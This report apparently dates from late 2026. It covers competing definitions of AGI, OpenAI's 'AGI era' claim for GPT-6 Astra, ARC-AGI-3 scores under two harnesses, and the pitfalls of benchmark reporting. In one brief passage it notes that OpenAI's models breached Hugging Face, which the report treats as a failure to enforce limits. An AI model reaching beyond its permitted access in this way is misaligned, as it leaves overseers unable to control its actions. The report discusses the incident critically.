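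The failing result may depend on how the developer sets up the harness. Letting the system save notes between sessions and reread them, for example, might raise its memory score. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### A framework for judging the definitions

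Aguilera Briones's June 2026 framework does not identify a correct definition. It rates how well each one could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived, using five criteria:

- **Testability:** could competent evaluators agree on whether a system had passed?
- **Generality:** does the definition fix a broad range of abilities in advance, or require success under unfamiliar conditions?
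- **Autonomy:** is it clear whether the system must act on its own?
- **Comparison:** is it clear which people, or what other standard, the system has to match?
- **Stability:** will a pass mean the same thing in later years?

The framework separates DeepMind's scale from looser claims that an AI outperforms people at tasks, because only DeepMind's scale makes breadth a requirement.

| What counts as success | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
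|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Level on DeepMind's scale | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Replacing workers (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Range of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency in learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A separate audit records who wrote a definition, what they could gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal that decision, and who can change the rules. It produces no score. OpenAI wrote the definition in its own charter and named nobody to certify that a system meets it. The company could gain from either verdict, since declaring AGI might attract investors and denying it might keep regulators away. Hendrycks and colleagues come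 from many institutions, but they ran their own tests. ARC Prize is a nonprofit with public rules, though it designs the puzzles. Aguilera Briones stresses that an interest in the verdict doesn't make a definition wrong.

Aguilera Briones then tried the framework on the strong arrival claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could pass only under the loose task-performance definition, and then only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The systems rated "Emerging" on DeepMind's scale, and neither the mental-abilities test nor the learning test supported the claim. It could not be judged under the charter's definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers across the economy. The claim sounds stronger than it is because it mentions a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but requires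 success only on selected tasks instead of all ten abilities.

This is a good diagnosis, but the verdicts are provisional. One person chose the definitions, scored them, and wrote both the arrival claim and the loose definition under which it could pass. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other scorers would agree. The evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, so it cannot settle claims about the systems of late 2026. Some of it fit the claim poorly even when it was new. The framework relies on a 24% score from the ARC contest, but that was for the best low-cost entry, and the same report confirmed 54% for a commercial model with added software.

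### The case that human-level AI is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in Nature, makes the best-known argument that AGI has arrived. Its four authors, from fields including philosophy, linguistics and computer science, start by assuming that people have general intelligence. They argue that since no person knows everything or can do every mental task, a machine shouldn't have to either. It needs breadth, meaning ability in many areas, and enough depth in each. We can't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we judge their intelligence by what they say and do, and the authors argue that we should judge machines the same way.

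Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in one 2025 study people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which can't be a requirement because almost no human achieves it. They conclude that large language models (LLMs) meet the standard applied to people: "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Their case has become stronger since February, because independent mathematicians have verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, as Williams reported in November.

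People who claim that current models have general intelligence also have answers to the usual objections. When critics point out that models make things up, proponents reply that people have false memories. They compare models' lack of bodies to Stephen Hawking's physical limitations, which did not make him less intelligent. Models need far more examples than a child does, but proponents argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They also note that the Oracle of Delphi, like today's models, rarely acted unless someone asked.

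*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University, presents an earlier version of the argument. To explain how a clumsy system can still be general, it compares language models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but general because people could program it for many kinds of task.

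In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because in principle a huge table of stored answers could pass any typed test. We trust behaviour as evidence of intelligence in people because we already know they work much as we do. This is a strong argument about what intelligence is, but it matters less to an official who needs to know what a system can do. A table of stored answers would fail on any question its makers hadn't anticipated, and held-out tests can check for that.

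Daniel Story's more damaging objection is that Chen and colleagues begin with the common description of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but dismiss critics' demand for tasks that involve controlling a body as biased towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Chen and colleagues may be right that today's models have a kind of general intelligence, but that doesn't show that they can do almost everything a human mind can do.

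They also don't offer a test that a system could clearly fail. They decline to stipulate a definition, and they say any exact threshold would be arbitrary. That is reasonable in philosophy, but it would leave a regulator with nothing to apply. Marcus, one of their critics, has been more specific. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Later, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he and two colleagues argued that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world.

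### The case for dropping the label

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even if Chen and colleagues are right, a declaration of AGI, under any definition, should change nothing for businesses or policymakers. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and affected the world at once. AGI has no obvious threshold, and they expect its effects to arrive slowly, because companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. This took decades with electricity and computers.

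They also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (what people allow it to do). An AI that can plan a purchase can't make it without access to money. On this view, regulators should worry less about whether a model is AGI and more about which permissions it has. No definition of AGI would give them a useful warning. Definitions based on economic effects can only confirm AGI after those effects occur, those based on a system's inner workings are very hard to test, and those based on benchmarks encourage developers to train for the benchmark.

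The argument about the label has held up well. Several people have now declared that AGI has been achieved, and officials have learned very little from these declarations. OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking ability, not because of the label.

But that delay also counts against the claim in the essay's subtitle that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. An AI that can break into well-protected networks could do serious damage within days, without waiting for companies to adopt it. The distinction between capability and power also depends on people being able to enforce the limits they set, which OpenAI failed to do when its models breached Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan do allow for one kind of sudden change, since they recommend early-warning systems for AI that improves itself. The same reasoning supports thresholds for hacking and other dangerous abilities, which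 can all be defined without the word "AGI".

But some officials can't avoid the word. The Pentagon's steering committee still has to choose a definition for its policy on systems that approach or achieve AGI. If it adopts the loose task-performance definition, the policy will arguably cover models already on sale. If it adopts Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, no system with a published score has reached AGI, and the committee will have to decide whether 57% counts as approaching it.

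## What did independent tests show when OpenAI announced an "AGI era"?

ARC Prize had already tested Astra when OpenAI launched it on September 3, 2026, and published its own scores the same day, so reviewers did not have to rely on the company's word. Astra did very well, but its best scores were 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other, and OpenAI advertised the higher number.

### What Brockman and Huang said

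Brockman hedged more than "Welcome to the AGI era" suggests. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he added. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which he gave before the launch, he named the previous model, Astra and the next one as candidates, and said "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". The AGI Society also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

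Nobody can check whether Astra has crossed most people's threshold for AGI without first finding out what those thresholds are, and Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing". The technology news site TNW reports in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) that he used an OpenAI phrase, "generally smarter than humans", but that is still not a test. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI had in mind, what Astra had to be smarter at, and what tools it could use.

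Huang was blunter, writing on September 6 that "AGI has arrived" without defining the term. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and this was Huang's second declaration of AGI that year, as TechSpot (2026) pointed out. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents. Huang had good commercial reasons to write the post whether or not it was true, so it is very weak evidence that AGI had arrived.

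OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called an "irrelevant marketing term". The results were therefore the only part of the announcement that outsiders could examine, and Brockman particularly emphasized ARC-AGI-3.

### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 handmade, turn-based puzzle games. The player gets a few controls and no instructions, and has to work out by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning. In one game, the player must notice on the first level that objects move as mirror images of each other. On the second level, the mirror line can also move. A player who solved the first level by luck will probably get stuck on the second.

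Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize bases its official scores on a "semi-private" set, which it does not publish but has to send to developers' servers when it tests their models. That set had 55 games in June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

To measure human performance, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with this baseline, so a model that wins by trying everything will score badly.

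The scoring is harsher than it looks. In a critique of the benchmark, a commenter writing as momom2 explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic and that harder levels count for more. A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets about a quarter of the marks for that level. A player who finished every level of every game but took 40% more actions than the baseline would score only about 51%.

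When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each game, though many readers will take it to mean that people score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%, while momom2 put the figure between 40% and 80%. Both are rough estimates by outsiders, but both imply that an ordinary person would fall well short of a perfect score.

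### Two harnesses

In ARC Prize's *standard harness*, a model can keep notes that it writes to itself, but it loses the rest of its private reasoning after each action. The other harness, the *Provider Adapter*, uses features that the developer built for its own model. It keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, it uses what OpenAI calls "compaction" to condense the earlier part instead of deleting it.

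ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table gives costs to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
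| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness. At that setting the model has little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, so much of the gain may have come from the way the adapter handles the conversation. The cause remains unclear because the published tests changed both features at once. Testing each feature separately would help to identify it.

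In the standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than at none. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so it is unclear whether a little reasoning really hurts performance or the low score was chance. The small differences between the adapter scores could also be chance. The well-known 99.9% is the best of six runs, which scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

Each of the twelve runs also cost more than $10,000, the limit for a single run under ARC Prize's published testing policy. The extra spending doesn't make the scores wrong, but anyone comparing Astra with an earlier model should check whether that model was tested on as large a budget.

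### Compared with people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its lead over all the human players is even larger than these figures suggest, because the baseline is a median for each level that excludes people who gave up on it, so Astra was compared with the more successful players.

Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize predicted that machines would still need many more actions than people even after they learned to win. Instead, it found that a model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

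Recordings of the games give some idea of how Astra did it. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to keep track of objects, rules and unfinished plans. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of moves. These notes are better evidence of learning than the score alone, because an outsider can check them against the moves.

ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. If the semi-private set still had 55 games, Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, nearly 27 times as much, and its best standard run cost about $475 per game. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On these games, Astra met the efficiency part of that definition when measured by number of actions, but fell far short when measured by cost.

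### Which score should count?

The case for the standard harness is that it treats every developer's model alike. If each company brings its own software, the ranking partly measures the skill of its engineers. In a test by Duke University researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had built by hand for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar game, The Decoder reports. The people who built the harness had done the learning, and the model could not repeat it without them. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to win under the standard conditions, without special help.

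OpenAI made the opposite case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved an open problem in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game, yet scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's researchers found that Sol had to work out each game afresh on every move because the harness discarded its earlier reasoning. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness began deleting the oldest moves too. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

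OpenAI argues that ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, already use these settings, so a test without them measures a product that nobody uses. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize replied at the time that official scores should not depend on settings specific to one provider. By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores both with and without them. According to Noqta, its co-founder Chollet rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use. That rule permits the adapter but not the one from the Duke experiment.

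The standard harness is better for ranking models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people because it lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, as the human testers could. The adapter is also closer to what a customer would get. An official who wants to know what Astra can do should therefore start from the adapter's higher score.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* took a harder line. Its numbers are right, but its headline goes too far. Sol had the same two settings in July and reached only 38.3%. That score was on the public games, but ARC Prize expects scores on the two sets of games to be within 15 points of each other, so Sol would still have been far behind Astra. The model must account for much of the difference between their scores.

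A stronger objection is that older models could also reach top scores with more elaborate software. On August 25, nine days before Astra's launch, Bedi (2026) reported in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent built on GPT-5.6 had won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. Agents in that project learned from one another's manuals, which is much more help than the adapter gives, and anyone can study the public games. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the standard harness, reached 99.95% in a general-purpose one, according to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. If a model that few people call AGI can get nearly the same score with suitable software, the score cannot be very strong evidence of AGI.

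### The wrong comparison

The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's score came from the adapter, while the other two came from the standard harness. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra in its own harness with two settings changed, but not that the older models played without those changes. TNW repeated the comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it.

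In the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%. That is an eightfold improvement in about two months, and Astra's score is more than double Opus 5's. OpenAI had little need to exaggerate. It also knew of a fairer figure for Sol, the 38.3% it had published in July.

OpenAI changed other numbers in the announcement after first posting it. Fortune's reporter compared archived copies of the page (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). The table shows the largest changes. FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, and this version of ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn recently discovered software flaws into working attacks.

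| Result | First version, September 3 | About three hours later | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Sol on FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol on recent ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

These changes temporarily doubled Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics, from about 10 points to about 20. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points" and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Fable 5.1's score fell by more than that, about ten points, but the drop may reflect only four questions, since most of the published percentages fit a test of 41 problems. A later version of the announcement gives Fable 5.1's score as 87.8% again.

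OpenAI gave conflicting explanations for the ExploitBench figure. It first told Fortune that it might restore the 5.5% because Sol had reached 11.5% at a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In the later version, OpenAI restored the 5.5% but added a footnote attributing it to a limit on the number of turns, which real customers would not face. The first explanation makes 5.5% the right figure for customers, while the second suggests that it is too low. The test contains only 20 flaws, so the difference between 5.5% and 11.5% is roughly one flaw.

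Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get a better score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical document omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, thought last-minute changes were normal but wanted companies to say what had changed. The evidence is mixed. Some edits made Astra look better, but OpenAI reversed several of them, and other edits improved competitors' scores. Two Anthropic models each gained one to two points on a healthcare test.

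A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published announcement gave 99.9%. These scores match ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI probably just switched to the better of two genuine runs. OpenAI discloses that its table uses the best score at any effort level. Readers can trace the change only because ARC Prize, an independent tester, published every run.

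### Why ARC Prize would not call it AGI

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The main reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. Their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it. A manager dealing with a quarrel between two employees has none of these advantages. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, similarly said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only "a very specific part of AGI". ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect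 score would not be proof of AGI, so it did not change the standard after Astra met it.

Astra improved less on broader tests. OpenAI's table includes the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 61.2, barely above the 60.9 of its predecessor, Sol, though it had improved on Sol eightfold at puzzle games. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. TNW reports that Astra made big gains on some of the firm's tests, such as long pieces of office work, but did worse than Sol on others, including banking support and scientific programming. On AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, OpenAI reports a score of 41.4% for Astra, more than twice Sol's but still under half. These results are uneven for a system whose supporters say it has general intelligence. The index scores also make it hard to see why the AGI era should begin with Astra rather than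 with a rival that scores higher overall.

The AGI Society went through the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence and looked for a result from Astra on each. It had only evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest: Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain. The survey also covered proposals that require a robot to make coffee or a machine to hold down ordinary jobs. The society concluded that Astra had results on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly evaluated it on others. The claim of breadth therefore rested partly on things nobody had checked, although a missing result is not a failure and some of these tests are old or vague.

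Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI also announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only turned it into a form that a computer could check and then verified it. This is good evidence of Astra's skill at formal mathematics, and of what OpenAI's next model may be able to do, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof.

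The AGI Society warns against adding up abilities from several systems in this way. A company might have one model that proves theorems, another that remembers what it learns and a third that can run an office, and still have no single system with general intelligence. Eon's 91% figure for its virtual fly involved the same kind of mistake.

### The sceptics were wrong too

In the spring of 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Critics of AI could contrast this with a human score of 100%. Both numbers were accurate in a sense, but the comparison became badly outdated.

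| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| About June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not labelled |
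| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not labelled |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not labelled |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not labelled |

The scores in the standard-harness rows are the safest to compare, and they rise from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. Even these are not perfectly comparable, because ARC Prize changed the standard prompt around the beginning of June to invite models more explicitly to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt may have helped a little, but it can hardly explain a rise of this size, since Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5%.

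The contrast was also misleading when it was new. A typical person would not have scored 100%, and the quadratic penalty pushes slow players close to zero even when they win. The harness probably made the models look worse as well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings and reasoning traces to find out why the two models failed. GPT-5.5 mistook one unfamiliar game for Breakout, and in another it noticed the mirror effect but kept returning to other theories, such as Tetris and Pong. ARC Prize saw this as a weakness in the model's ability to settle on an explanation. That may be right, but a player that forgot its reasoning after every move would probably behave similarly. OpenAI's July experiment suggests that both this weakness and the lost reasoning contributed, since Sol did much better when it could remember its reasoning but still failed most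 of the test.

A legislator could reasonably have concluded from the spring results that AI was very bad at learning unfamiliar games, but would have been mistaken to assume that this would still be true by the end of the year. Walsh's response to Astra carries a similar risk. He said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but he did not name one, so his claim is as hard to check as Brockman's claim of an "AGI era".

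In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research firm Forrester accused independent critics of changing their standards for AGI as models improve. Its main example is Marcus, who dismissed Huang's post as offering "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but in this argument he relied on the ten tasks he had proposed with Brundage, some of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. Marcus was right about Huang's post, but Forrester still has a point, because a critic with two standards can use whichever one a new model has not yet met.

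ARC Prize's *Results* lists the November scores in a single column without naming the harness. That column places GPT-6's adapter score above GPT-5.6's standard score, as OpenAI's table does. The later scores near 100% probably came from adapters too, but the list does not confirm this. Not every developer had caught up. In the same column, Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%, about the same as GPT-5.5 in the spring.

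## When can a capability result be trusted and repeated?

Nearly all the scores in the argument over Astra were genuine, in that a model took the test and got that result, but a genuine score can still be used to support a false claim. The model may have been trained on similar questions, the developer may have reported only the best of many runs, or people may have done part of the work without being credited. The test may also measure something other than the advertised ability, or have so few questions that luck decides the result.

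### True scores, false claims

Contamination usually means that a model has seen a test's answers, but knowing the format can also help it. ARC Prize's older grid puzzles store each colour as a number, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the model knew a lot of ARC data. They could not tell how much this had helped, or whether anyone had intended it. A held-out test set protects much less against practice on similar puzzles than against memorised answers.

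Choosing the best of many runs raises a score even if the model is no better. Suppose a model's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. One run gives a fair estimate, but the best of ten will be about 6 points too high on average. Astra's score of 99.9%, for example, was the best of six runs.

Extra attempts at each question can have an even larger effect. A system with a 20% chance of solving any given puzzle on one try has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports raising one small model's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9% by giving it more and better guesses. The paper disclosed this method, which was its main subject. A press release that gave only the second figure would have misled readers about what the model could do in a single try.

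When OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, it initially left some human work uncredited. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that the company corrected its announcement to acknowledge Spanish researchers, and quotes the claim "the method is ours" in its headline. A Spanish mathematics blog identified the researchers as Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the problem for years, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez Zoroa (Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026)). Their contribution doesn't make the proof any less correct, but a proof that builds on a method people spent years developing is weaker evidence of AI capability than one an AI system produces from the problem alone.

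A test that measures the wrong thing can also make a model look worse than it is. In *agents in biology*, Luebbert describes asking several AI agents to retrieve genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a database virologists use. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build reliable datasets. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% once her team gave them a retrieval tool called gget virus. The first test partly measured how hard the database was for an agent to use, so an official who saw only that result would have underrated the models.

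### How much a short test can tell

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that testers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model has a true success rate *p* and answers *n* independent questions, the usual size of the difference, called the standard error, is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 8 points, so it runs from 72% to 88%. If testers repeated the test with many fresh sets of questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

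Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The margin on the difference between two models is wider, since luck affects both scores. The table assumes that each model scores about 80% and that the two take separate tests.

| Questions | Margin on one score | Margin on the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | ±25 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±11 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±6 points |
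| 1,600 | ±2 points | ±3 points |

Two models 5 points apart on a 100-question test may be equally good, because chance alone can produce that gap. If both answer the same questions, a reviewer can compare them question by question, which usually narrows the margin of error. Related questions widen it, because ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages.

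The formula works badly for scores near 0% or 100%, where statisticians use other methods. It also accounts only for luck in the choice of questions. If a model scored 100% because it had memorised every answer, no margin of error would show this.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) describes HRM, a small AI system with a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for details. The design was inspired by the way regions of the brain work at different speeds. Most of the researchers worked at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. HRM had only 27 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts in training, and learned from about 1,000 examples.

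The team reported that HRM scored 40.3% on the first version of ARC-AGI, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7. They called it a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation". They also found that activity was more varied in the slow module than in the fast one, by a ratio of 2.98. They considered this close to a ratio of 2.25 in the mouse cortex, but acknowledged that the evidence was only correlational.

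After social media posts about HRM drew more than 4 million views, ARC Prize checked the result and published its findings that August in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles, at a total cost of $148.50. On the harder second version of the benchmark, it scored 2% (two or three of 120 puzzles), which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

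ARC Prize had expected a small drop and thought this one was on the high side of normal. If the model had been badly overfitted to the public puzzles, it might have scored 10% or less on the hidden ones. Sampling error alone could explain the difference, since the margin of error when comparing 400 public puzzles with 100 hidden ones is about 10 points. The retest therefore broadly confirmed the score.

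It did not confirm that HRM was better than its rivals. Wang and colleagues had tested HRM on the public puzzles but compared it with the rivals' scores from ARC Prize's official leaderboard, which uses harder, hidden puzzles. On the hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32%, slightly below o3-mini-high's 34.5%, a difference too small to mean much. HRM was still remarkably good for its size.

### What drove the score

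To find out why HRM did well, ARC Prize changed one part at a time.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary network of the same size | Drop of about 5 points at most |
| Let the model revise its answer once during training instead of never | Rise of 13 points |
| Allow up to eight rounds during training instead of one | Score doubled |
| Train only on the puzzles used in the test, without 560 others | Fall from 41% to 31% |
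| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |

The ordinary network, a transformer of the standard design behind today's language models, did nearly as well, so the brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little. Much more of the score came from what ARC Prize calls the *outer loop*, in which the model drafts an answer and decides whether to stop or feed the draft back in for another round. Training with the loop mattered more than using it during the test. A model trained with it scored over 15 points higher than one trained without it, even when both had only one try at an answer.

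Wang and colleagues had also compared HRM with a transformer and reported that HRM scored more than twice as high. But they had introduced the hierarchy and the mechanism that controls the outer loop together, so their comparison could not show which one had helped, whereas ARC Prize tested the two separately.

ARC Prize's comparison also has a limitation. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* that the two networks had equal numbers of parameters but HRM used more computation. This strengthens the case against the hierarchy, because HRM led by only about 5 points despite the extra computation.

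The test also measured something different in HRM than it does in people, who work out a puzzle's rule from its examples. When HRM answers, it receives a grid and an identification number but not the examples, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that number. ARC Prize stresses that this was not a leak, because the model was never given the test answers. But HRM cannot attempt a puzzle whose number was missing from its training data, so its score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a new problem after training.

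Those identification numbers also make the model bigger than its advertised 27 million parameters. Neri and colleagues found that the table storing what HRM learns about them has another 449 million. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that having few parameters does not guarantee proportionally little computation, because this kind of model uses the same layers many times.

The Sudoku claim needs a similar correction. Wang and colleagues wrote that HRM reached near-perfect accuracy from only 1,000 examples, but that accuracy appears to come from experiments with 3.8 million training puzzles. With 1,000 training puzzles, HRM's accuracy was 54.5%, the figure later researchers started from.

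HRM was still worth taking seriously. Chollet and colleagues report that a successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, replaced the two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters and reached 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second. Its designer kept the repeated revision and dropped the pair of networks, a choice consistent with ARC Prize's results. The successor's score also needs scrutiny, because Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a substantial part of it came from voting among answers to many altered copies of each puzzle. ARC Prize had found that voting made little difference to HRM.

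### Repeating a result on a closed model

ARC Prize could test HRM with components removed because Sapient had released the code. Outsiders cannot do this with Astra or most other leading models, which run on their developers' servers. They can only send questions and read answers, and the developer may change the model before anyone repeats the test. Repeating a result on a closed model therefore depends on what the developer and the first tester provide.

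| What others need | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A fixed, dated version of the model | The second test examines a different model under the same name |
| The exact prompts, settings and harness | A change of software looks like a change in ability, as with Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% |
| Full logs of inputs, outputs and actions | Nobody can spot a human hint, a leaked answer or a scoring mistake |
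| The cost | Buyers expect a result that they cannot afford to reproduce |
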